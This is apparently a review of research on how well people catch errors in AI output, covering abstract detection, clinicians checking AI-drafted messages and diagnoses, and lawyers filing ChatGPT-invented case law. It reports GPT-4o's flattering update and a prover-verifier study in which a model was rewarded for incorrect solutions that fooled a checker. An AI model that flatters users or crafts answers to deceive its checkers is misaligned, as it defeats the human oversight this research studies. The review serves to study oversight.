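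The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence about how well people detect errors. People noticed the flattery quickly, but the episode doesn't show how many false statements they accepted before OpenAI withdrew the update. To measure whether approval training makes errors harder to catch, researchers would need to have people judge matched wrong answers that a commercial model gave before and after the training.

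### Rewards other than approval

Wen and colleagues' control suggests that rewarding correct answers would avoid most of the harm. But such a reward doesn't require the working to be clear, and other research found that it can also make outputs harder to check. OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when assessing solutions from models trained solely to get the right answer as they did with less optimised solutions.

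*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the source of this finding, also tested rewarding clarity. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that it wrongly accepted.

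As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The drop in accuracy on sneaky solutions supports a step in Wen and colleagues' argument, that a model trained to fool an automatic judge can also fool people. But the researchers deliberately rewarded deception, so the experiment can't show how often it arises by accident.

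Models trained to produce clearer solutions were less accurate than those trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In its experiments, this made solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with human checkers to future work.

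## Scientists tested on machine-written and altered abstracts

Most participants in the reading experiments knew little about the subjects they were judging. Scientists who read abstracts from their own field know more, but in the best-known experiments with scientists, they judged who wrote an abstract rather than whether it was correct.

### Who wrote the abstract?

For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (2023), Gao, Howard and colleagues collected 50 abstracts from recent issues of five leading medical journals. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, they gave it each paper's title and asked for an abstract in the journal's style. ChatGPT couldn't look up the papers, so it made up the results.

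Four members of the research team then read 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated but not which. They recognised 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged seven of the 50 real ones (14%), which gives a d′ of about 1.5 for telling the two apart. They said the task was surprisingly difficult.

The abstracts the scientists suspected seemed vague and formulaic. They also looked at details such as clinical trial registration numbers and alternative spellings. The invented patient counts probably didn't help much, because they were realistic. ChatGPT gave studies of high blood pressure far more patients than studies of rare diseases, and the sizes of its patient groups correlated with the real ones (0.76 on a logarithmic scale).

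The reviewers were judging whether a machine had written each abstract, and most of the cues they mentioned concern style. The 68% is therefore not a detection rate for fabricated research, even though every generated abstract reported invented results. An accurate summary in the same vague style would have looked just as suspicious, and a real abstract with one false number would probably have passed.

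Linguists did worse on a similar test. Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, recruited 72 people from the editorial boards of leading applied linguistics journals and showed each of them four abstracts. Participants identified the author correctly 38.9% of the time (44.1% for human abstracts and 33.7% for AI ones). Because "not sure" counted as a wrong answer, someone choosing at random among the seven options on the rating scale would have scored 43% rather than 50%.

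In this experiment, ChatGPT was by then running GPT-4 and had more source material. Casal and Kessler gave it the full papers in parts, had it summarise each part, and asked it to write an abstract from the summaries. It could therefore include the specific details that readers tend to associate with human authors. One of the seven linguists interviewed said an AI might have left out the name of a particular university. Judgments based on an abstract's specificity or vagueness were right in only two of seven cases, and those based on its flow were right in two of nine.

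The linguists' low score doesn't show that they missed any errors, because the AI abstracts may have been accurate and nobody asked the linguists to check. A reader who correctly recognises an abstract as machine-written may still overlook a mistake in it. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* assessed accuracy separately from quality and authorship. Eight experts rated the quality of abstracts for 30 biology papers and guessed which were generated. They gave the generated abstracts an average of 4.7 out of 10 for quality and the real ones 8.1, but neither a low quality rating nor a correct guess about authorship shows that an expert detected an error.

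### People who recognise AI text well

Experience with language models can make people very good at telling whether a text was written by a person or by AI. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles, half of them from American newspapers and magazines and half generated by AI from the same headlines. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, recognised 57% of the AI articles but also labelled 52% of the human ones as AI. They did little better than guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

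Five people who often used language models for writing recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles across five rounds. In the last round, the researchers had OpenAI's o1-pro model write articles that avoided the giveaways the five had listed, and the majority vote was still right every time. Individuals were less reliable, and one caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

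The five may not be typical of frequent users. Russell and colleagues noticed that one person with this background did almost perfectly, then recruited four similar people. They also did well, but five people are too few to show how many frequent users have the skill.

Word choice was the most common clue, mentioned in 53% of all explanations. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers, but the articles probably contained errors. A person named Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude, and only one of the five readers noticed such names. Readers also noticed that quotations sounded too formal or too much alike. An invented expert with an invented quotation is a serious error in a news article, but these readers noticed it as a quirk of style.

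Other professionals without this kind of experience have done less well. In a German study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Software can now do much better. Yuan, Guo and colleagues tested 15 language models as detectors on short passages in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026). The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 99.2% of the time on average. Text from newer models was generally harder to recognise.

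Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that editing makes the distinction between human and machine text less clear, so there may be no clear answer about who wrote a passage.

### Judging source and truth separately

On JudgeGPT, an online research platform, participants read short news items and use three separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine wrote the item, whether it is legitimate or fake, and how familiar they are with the topic. Most participants are educated Europeans rather than scientists. The fake items are false news stories, not a model's unintended errors.

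Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, analysed 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants on the platform. Participants gave machine-written and human-written items similar ratings when judging whether a human or a machine wrote them. About 98% of the items were machine-written, which weakens the comparison because it leaves only around 50 judgments of human text.

The paper also reports that "domain expertise" predicts accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 for judging source and 0.29 for judging truth. Expertise here meant how familiar people said they were with fake news, not how much they knew about the topic. When nearly every item comes from a machine, people who guess "machine" more often will be right about the source more often, even if they can't tell machine text from human text.

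A second paper on the platform, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, August 2026), supports that interpretation. It reports 2,438 judgments from 504 participants. People familiar with fake news were more suspicious (a correlation of 0.20) but hardly more accurate (all correlations below 0.12). The two papers use the same archived dataset, so they are not independent tests, but the later analysis gives little reason to think this kind of expertise helps.

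The August paper also gives separate accuracy figures for source and truth.

| Machine-written items | Source judged correctly | Truth judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate news | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| Fake news | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants recognised fewer than half of the legitimate items as machine-written, yet judged about two thirds of them to be true, so they could judge the content without recognising that a machine wrote it. If the fake items are treated as errors, participants detected 75% of them and wrongly flagged 34% of the legitimate items, for a d′ of about 1.1. The two judgments weren't completely independent, as participants attributed fake items to a machine more often than they did legitimate ones, perhaps because they expect machines to get things wrong.

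### Do people tire?

Accuracy on source and truth also seemed to change differently as people worked through more items. In the August paper, accuracy on truth fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30, while accuracy on source stayed at about 56%. The earlier paper reports that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, and it attributes the decline to fatigue.

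The two descriptions give different starting points for the decline, which may be based on very few people. The August paper's totals work out to an average of about five items per participant. The earlier paper's totals work out to only about two, although it also reports that everyone judged at least five, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgments. Participants who reached 30 items were unusual, and Loth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for people dropping out.

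It is also unclear what tired participants got wrong. According to the earlier paper, people answered "fake" more often as they went on. That habit would make them catch more false items, so their accuracy would fall because they wrongly flagged legitimate ones. A tired proofreader who stops reading closely would instead miss errors.

Slower judgments were more accurate. Half of the judgments took 34 seconds or less, and 67.3% of these were right about truth, compared with 74.1% of the slower ones. For source, the figures were 47.8% and 56.4%. But participants chose their own pace, as in the other reading experiments, so the difference may arise because more careful people read more slowly.

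### Spotting altered results

BrainBench, a test of neuroscience knowledge, comes closer to measuring error detection because experts must choose which of two sets of results is right. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) made an altered version of each abstract they took from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team wrote 200 of the altered versions, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

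The writers reversed the main finding by changing as little of the results as they could, and they kept the background and methods the same. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or replace "decreases" with "increases". They also altered any later sentence that would have revealed the change. The false version had to be consistent and well written, so that only knowledge of neuroscience could help a reader reject it.

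The participants were 171 neuroscientists, from students to professors, with an average of ten years' experience. Each saw nine pairs of abstracts and chose the one they thought was real in each pair. On the pairs written by people, they were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers for which participants rated their expertise on the abstract highest, accuracy rose only slightly, to 66.2%.

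Signal detection theory allows these scores to be compared with results from other experiments. Under its usual assumptions, 63.4% in a choice between two items corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If the experts had judged one abstract at a time, without favoring either answer, they would have detected about 60% of the altered abstracts and wrongly rejected about 40% of the real ones.

The test was in some ways easier than checking a real abstract, because the experts knew that exactly one version was false and coloured text marked the passages that differed. But they had no access to the paper or its data, and Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted using outside sources. Even an excellent neuroscientist would sometimes choose the wrong version, because real experiments sometimes have surprising results. The test measures how well experts can predict a result from the methods, which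 is only one way a reader might catch a false claim.

The experts were right more often when they felt more confident, so they had some sense of when they might be wrong. That is encouraging compared with the programmers who trusted their insecure code.

Language models averaged 81.4% on the same pairs, and each of the 15 models did better than the experts. Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the words in each version from the words before them, and counted the better-predicted version as its choice. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with altered results, so they had also been using the background and methods. Tests gave no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

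People and models found different pairs difficult, with a correlation of only 0.15. Experts may therefore catch errors that a model misses, even if they catch fewer overall. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* by combining the experts' judgments with those of three Llama 2 models on the pairs altered by GPT-4. Adding human judgments improved every combination of models, but the benefit depended on giving more weight to confident answers. The researchers chose models that were not much better than the experts, and they expect people to add less as models improve.

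### Looking for errors in whole papers

A scientist reviewing a full paper has more evidence than an abstract provides, but also much more to check. In controlled trials summarised by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Reviewers have also missed invented references in papers that were accepted.

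Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, ran the largest review by scientists of AI-written papers. They built a system that produced 166 papers on AI research without human help, then selected 88 volunteer reviewers, mostly PhD students. Of these, 55 wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. Unusually, the team gave the reviewers the code, experiment logs and raw results, and instructed them to check the papers against these records for eight kinds of problem, including invented citations and unverifiable results.

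Reviewers reported such problems in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Nobody independently established which papers really had problems, so these percentages are not detection rates. But most papers had two or three reviewers, so their agreement provides a rough check. The 47 reports would have covered about 23 papers if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, and about 42 if the reports had been spread randomly across the reviews. The actual figure of 39 suggests that reviewers seldom agreed about which papers had problems. They may have missed many problems, raised false alarms, or differed over what was serious enough to report.

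Reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper the lowest rating and 2.0% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. Tang and colleagues infer that these problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds an invented result will naturally lower the rating, and one who already dislikes a paper may look harder for faults. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found that raters reported more factual errors in answers that were irrelevant to the question.

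Access to the records matters because many faults are not visible in the finished text. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a test of how well audits could identify hidden faults in AI-run research. The audits were 53.7% accurate with only the manuscript and 81.5% accurate with records of the work behind it. Neither human nor automated checkers can tell from a plausible number whether the experiment produced it. In another evaluation the paper cites, four of seven AI-written manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

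Developers can check their own systems' work this way. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) compared the unedited papers its system wrote with the system's code and results, and found no invented references but other errors. The comparison did not measure how many of these errors an outside reader would have noticed.

Careful expert checking is also slow. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of published papers were correct, important and supported by evidence. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. The study treated their verdicts as the correct answers, so it can't show how many false criticisms they accepted.

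None of these studies planted errors in AI-written papers and counted how many scientists found, but researchers have planted errors in existing papers to test AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of adding a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in astrophysics and machine learning papers, while two older-style specialised reviewers caught almost none. The better systems caught a much larger share of errors than the quarter to a third that human reviewers found in the earlier trials, but the papers and errors were different, and Litvak didn't count false alarms.

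## Clinicians checking AI-drafted messages and diagnostic advice

In many hospitals, doctors now routinely check AI-written text. When a patient sends a message through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, which the doctor edits and sends. The doctor has more information than the neuroscientists who judged altered abstracts, because the doctor can compare the draft with the patient's message.

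### Replies to patients

Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted messages to patients in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them.

Four of the drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani describe in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. One had a typographical error, one gave outdated vaccination advice, one misstated how urgent a possible blood clot was, and one failed to raise the possibility of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The typographical error was in the name of a medicine, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

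PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors checked responses containing four errors and missed 66.6% of them on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error. One doctor corrected all four, and the other 19 corrected little more than one each on average.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each wrong draft without changing a word. At least four others edited each draft but missed the error. A record that a doctor edited a draft therefore doesn't show that the doctor found the error.

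In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, and 70% thought they were accurate. These ratings had some basis, since most of the drafts were accurate, but 19 of the 20 doctors had just sent at least one reply containing an error.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the misses, including automation bias, overwork and a loss of vigilance after a run of good drafts. The simulation can't separate these reasons or show how many doctors would have made the same mistakes in their own replies, because every doctor worked with AI drafts. A doctor who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance, for example, might have given the outdated advice without an AI draft.

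### An emergency that looked like a stomach bug

The ketoacidosis draft shows why errors in a fluent reply can be hard to spot. In diabetic ketoacidosis, the body has too little insulin to use sugar for energy, so it burns fat instead, which makes acids called ketones build up in the blood. The condition can be fatal without urgent treatment.

The message was about a child with what Medical Economics calls textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Some of the usual signs, such as vomiting and stomach pain, also occur with a stomach virus. Others are not typical of a virus, including great thirst, weight loss, deep and rapid breathing, and frequent urination. A child losing fluid by vomiting would normally urinate less.

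The AI's draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Its fault was an omission, so a doctor could check every line and find nothing false. To notice the omission, a doctor had to go back to the patient's message and consider what else could explain the symptoms, which five of the 20 did.

Unlike an omission, the misspelled medicine was visible on the page, yet no more than seven doctors corrected it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Four errors are too few to establish that the two kinds are equally hard to spot, but the similar rates suggest that many doctors were not checking closely enough for the difference to matter.

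### Wrong diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

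Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice; the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

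The trial assigned the flawed advice to doctors at random, so the errors very probably caused the drop. All the doctors had taken a course in critical evaluation, which didn't fully protect them. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped.

The scores cover all six cases, but only three had wrong advice, which is one reason they are not detection rates. If the doctors did as well as the control group on the other three, their first choice was correct in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. But NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. Doctors who didn't could reach the right diagnosis without detecting an error. If those doctors did as well as the control group, the ones who read the wrong advice were right only about 49% of the time.

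Even that figure, which rests on two assumptions, does not measure detection. One doctor might realise the advice was wrong but choose a different wrong diagnosis, and another might have got the case wrong without any advice.

The results fit anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, but they don't isolate it. The doctors chose when to look at the recommendations, so some may have reached the right diagnosis and then abandoned it because they trusted ChatGPT more than themselves. To measure anchoring, researchers have to vary whether clinicians see the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own judgment. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research that did this and found that clinicians who saw the suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. In Biro's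 simulation, the reply was already written when the doctor opened the message, which may have made the stomach virus explanation harder to question.

### Experience helps, but not enough

Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience in a mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating for each scan and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

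| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column gives a lower limit on the detection rate, since a radiologist could reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one. Very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, so experience helped much more clearly here than in the code reviews. Even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Fluent writing can't explain these errors, because each suggestion was only a category on a scale. Apparently, believing that the suggestion came from a capable machine was enough to mislead the radiologists.

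### Notes and summaries

Doctors also check longer documents, such as the notes that AI scribes draft for patients' records after listening to consultations. Biro and Ratwani describe a test in which people read out 11 scripts of real consultations while two commercial scribes took notes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, most often omissions, and doctors took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

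These figures don't give a detection rate, because the 127 errors include only those that reviewers noticed. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, which describes the same set-up, says that the medical residents who had played the doctor reviewed the notes to identify the errors.

Doctors should find some scribe errors easy to catch in notes of their own consultations. In a companion audit to their paper, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes had recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The doctor who made the call knows that no examination took place, unlike a colleague who reads the note later.

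Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find on their own. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays alongside the source text. They highlighted important source sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. The errors occurred naturally in Llama 3.3's output, and GPT-5 supplied the ground truth.

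In 38 reviews without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average, taking 11.4 minutes per review. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but GPT-5 classified only 15% of these as omissions. Judging by the average length of such documents, they highlighted more than a third of the source, so choosing as many sentences at random would have found more than a third of the omissions. Uncertainty in the ground truth may partly explain these results, since clinicians in a separate check disagreed with each other and with GPT-5's classifications about which omissions mattered, especially in short consultations.

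The clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences the source did not support. That figure overstates how many they recognised as false, because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch.

In another 37 reviews, software flagged likely errors. An average of 79.0% of omissions came to the clinicians' attention in the same amount of time, counting every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician agreed. The clinicians highlighted 60.3% themselves, and the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

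Reviewers can be much better at correcting other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors are often words that make no sense in their sentence, but when a language model leaves out an allergy, the rest of the note still reads smoothly.

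### Radiologists who know they are looking for errors

People also detect errors much more often when finding them is their only task. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave eight people 200 reports. Half had no errors, and the other half contained 120 mistakes that radiologists had made in routine work.

| Readers (two in each group) | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
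|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 17% |

The radiologists found more errors and raised fewer false alarms than the other readers, so their advantage came from knowledge rather than greater suspicion. Seniority made no clear difference among the radiologists, but it may have in an earlier study by Gertz and colleagues, summarised in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Senior radiologists in that study caught 89.3% of the errors seeded in radiology reports, while less senior radiologists caught 80.0%.

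These tasks favoured the readers. Zhou and colleagues left out errors that could be verified only by looking at the scan again, so the remaining errors were detectable from the text. The errors were also human-made, and a language model's may be harder to see. Of the four main kinds of error, the radiologists found mix-ups of location most easily. Juniors detected 88% of these and seniors 93%, compared with 72% and 75% of omissions.

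In *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists logged the errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2, or between 60% and 84% of the number planted. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total. They judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. A doctor may therefore notice an error in a draft and leave it in because it seems harmless.

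The radiologists didn't need long for each report. The fastest reader in the Gertz study averaged 25 seconds, while those in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* averaged between 109 and 193 seconds. The instructions may not explain the whole gap in detection between these readers and Biro's doctors, because the material also differed. Still, the gap resembles the one in the code reviews, where a sentence or two about security raised detection several-fold.

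### Would doctors check more carefully with real patients?

No patient could be harmed in any of these simulations, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work. Evidence from real inboxes appears to support this. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in a New York health system used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom adopted drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

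But doctors can ignore or edit a draft without finding an error in it. They may dislike its tone or its length, since the drafts in the pilots were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. In Biro's simulation, between 11 and 13 doctors edited each wrong draft, but only five to seven corrected the error. Doctors in real practice could therefore edit drafts often and still detect few errors. A real patient also would not supply knowledge that the doctor lacks, such as current vaccination guidance.

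Simulations may also overstate how well doctors catch errors. People who know that researchers will examine their edits may check more carefully than usual, and they may have more time. Qazi's participants had over 12 minutes per case, while primary care doctors get almost 50 patient messages a day on top of their appointments, according to Biro and Ratwani.

Errors were probably also more common in Biro's simulation than they are in practice. Four of its 18 drafts (22%) were wrong, while Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's drafts would have been unsafe to send unedited. The two figures are based on different definitions of an error, and newer models may do better than GPT-4. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of doctors checking drafts,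 they will miss a larger share of errors in practice than they did in the simulation.

Simulations remove some advantages of real practice, where doctors may know the patient and can open the full record or telephone the family. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a live consultation, the doctor can ask a question that exposes a wrong suggestion, but may never ask it after accepting the suggestion early.

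The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing laboratory and clinical performance. Radiologists missed more cancers in their normal clinical work than in the laboratory, where cancers were far more common. Responsibility for patients was evidently not enough to keep the miss rate down. The one-third detection rate in Biro's simulation therefore seems more likely to be too high than too low for routine messages, though the mammogram experiment involved a different task and no AI. A hospital could test this by placing fictional messages with flawed drafts in doctors' real inboxes.

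## Court records of invented case law

When a lawyer overlooks an AI system's mistake, a judge sometimes describes the failure in a public ruling. Since 2023, judges in many countries have written about briefs that cite nonexistent court decisions. These rulings concern real work with real consequences, which the simulations with doctors could not reproduce. Some record who read the brief, who signed it and who looked up the cases.

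Case citations are unusually easy to verify. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of US appeals courts. Anyone can look up the citation in a legal database and see which case is there.

### From the draft to the ruling

An invented case has to get past several people before it can influence a judge. Someone drafts the brief and a lawyer signs it. In US federal courts, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes the legal arguments have a proper basis. Opposing counsel then reads the brief to answer it. Staff in the clerk's office check matters such as format and deadlines, not whether the cases exist. The judge then reads both sides' briefs, often with help from law clerks, who are lawyers working as research assistants, and rules.

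In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, a passenger sued the airline after a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers wanted precedents showing that its bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

Steven Schwartz drafted the brief. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine", for cases that supported his argument. Some of the cases it gave him were invented. Schwartz confirmed two of the chatbot's cases through the research service but couldn't find one called *Varghese*. His testimony doesn't make clear whether he did this before filing the brief on 1 March or only before a second filing in April.

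Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had been Schwartz's colleague for more than 25 years and did not look up any of the cases. He testified that when he reviewed the brief, he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors.

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cases and told the court on 15 March, two weeks after the filing, that they couldn't find most of them. They listed seven that they couldn't find. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court searched for the cases itself, couldn't find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to supply copies.

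Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed the papers again. A close reader could have seen that something was wrong with the excerpts. *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death, turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. One of its three supposed judges sat on a different appeals court, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the invented decisions cites itself as a precedent. LoDuca testified that it had never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus.

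On 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's reply, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and said he would have seen the matter differently if they had owned up in March. Even the lawyers who represented Schwartz and the firm over the sanctions listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

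### Who caught the error

Lawyers have a good reason to look up the cases cited against them, and Avianca's were not the only ones to find invented cases this way. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the plaintiff told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) that a defense motion signed by four lawyers seemed to contain fabricated citations. The court searched for each one and found none.

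*Beyond the Mirage*, published by the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer spotted six invented cases in the defendant's opening brief. The defendant's side called them citation or formatting errors and then cited more invented cases. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

Opposing counsel can miss fabricated quotations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words, and the lawyer who filed the brief had not read the cases. One quotation attributed to *Heckert* condemned "frivolous litigation tactics", but the words "frivolous" and "tactics" appear nowhere in that decision, which is about whether an estate agent had to pay the clients' legal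 fees.

The opposing lawyers answered his arguments on their merits and won. The court fined him $10,000 but refused to make him pay their legal fees. It noted that they had not reported the fake quotations and had apparently learned of them from the court's order, according to a law library blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). Perhaps they saw that the arguments were weak and felt no need to check the quotations.

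In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, and the two sides disagreed about which documents the insurer could keep from her. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle the dispute. Both sides submitted their briefs at the same time, so Wilner was the first person outside Lacey's legal team to read hers critically, with no help from opposing counsel in finding errors.

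In his order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner writes that the cited authorities persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up on Westlaw, a legal database. One long quotation was not in the decision cited for it, and another decision, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not exist. He emailed the lawyers, and about two hours later they sent a new version that corrected these two errors but still had around half a dozen others. Wilner learned that AI had been used only after he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath.

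About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. Wilner caught two of these on his first reading, or roughly 22%, but he had looked up only some of the cases, so the figure mostly reflects how many he checked. He writes that the fake material almost ended up in a judicial order, which he calls the "scarier outcome".

The errors came from an outline that a lawyer at one firm had produced with AI tools. He sent it to a second firm, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. They did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Nobody at either firm seems to have checked the citations. Wilner refused to consider the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

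In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer's contract dispute with a Mississippi city, both sides filed invented citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi raised the problem on its own initiative in an *Order to Show Cause* (2025), after Judge Sharion Aycock had begun reviewing the city's motions. FindLaw reports that three filings contained nonexistent cases and that all four lawyers in the case had signed filings. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer and a local one. Aycock removed all four from the case in June 2026, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* (2026).

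A second signature, as in *Withers* and *Mata*, does not add a second check if the person signing assumes that the drafter has already looked up the cited cases.

### Invented cases in rulings

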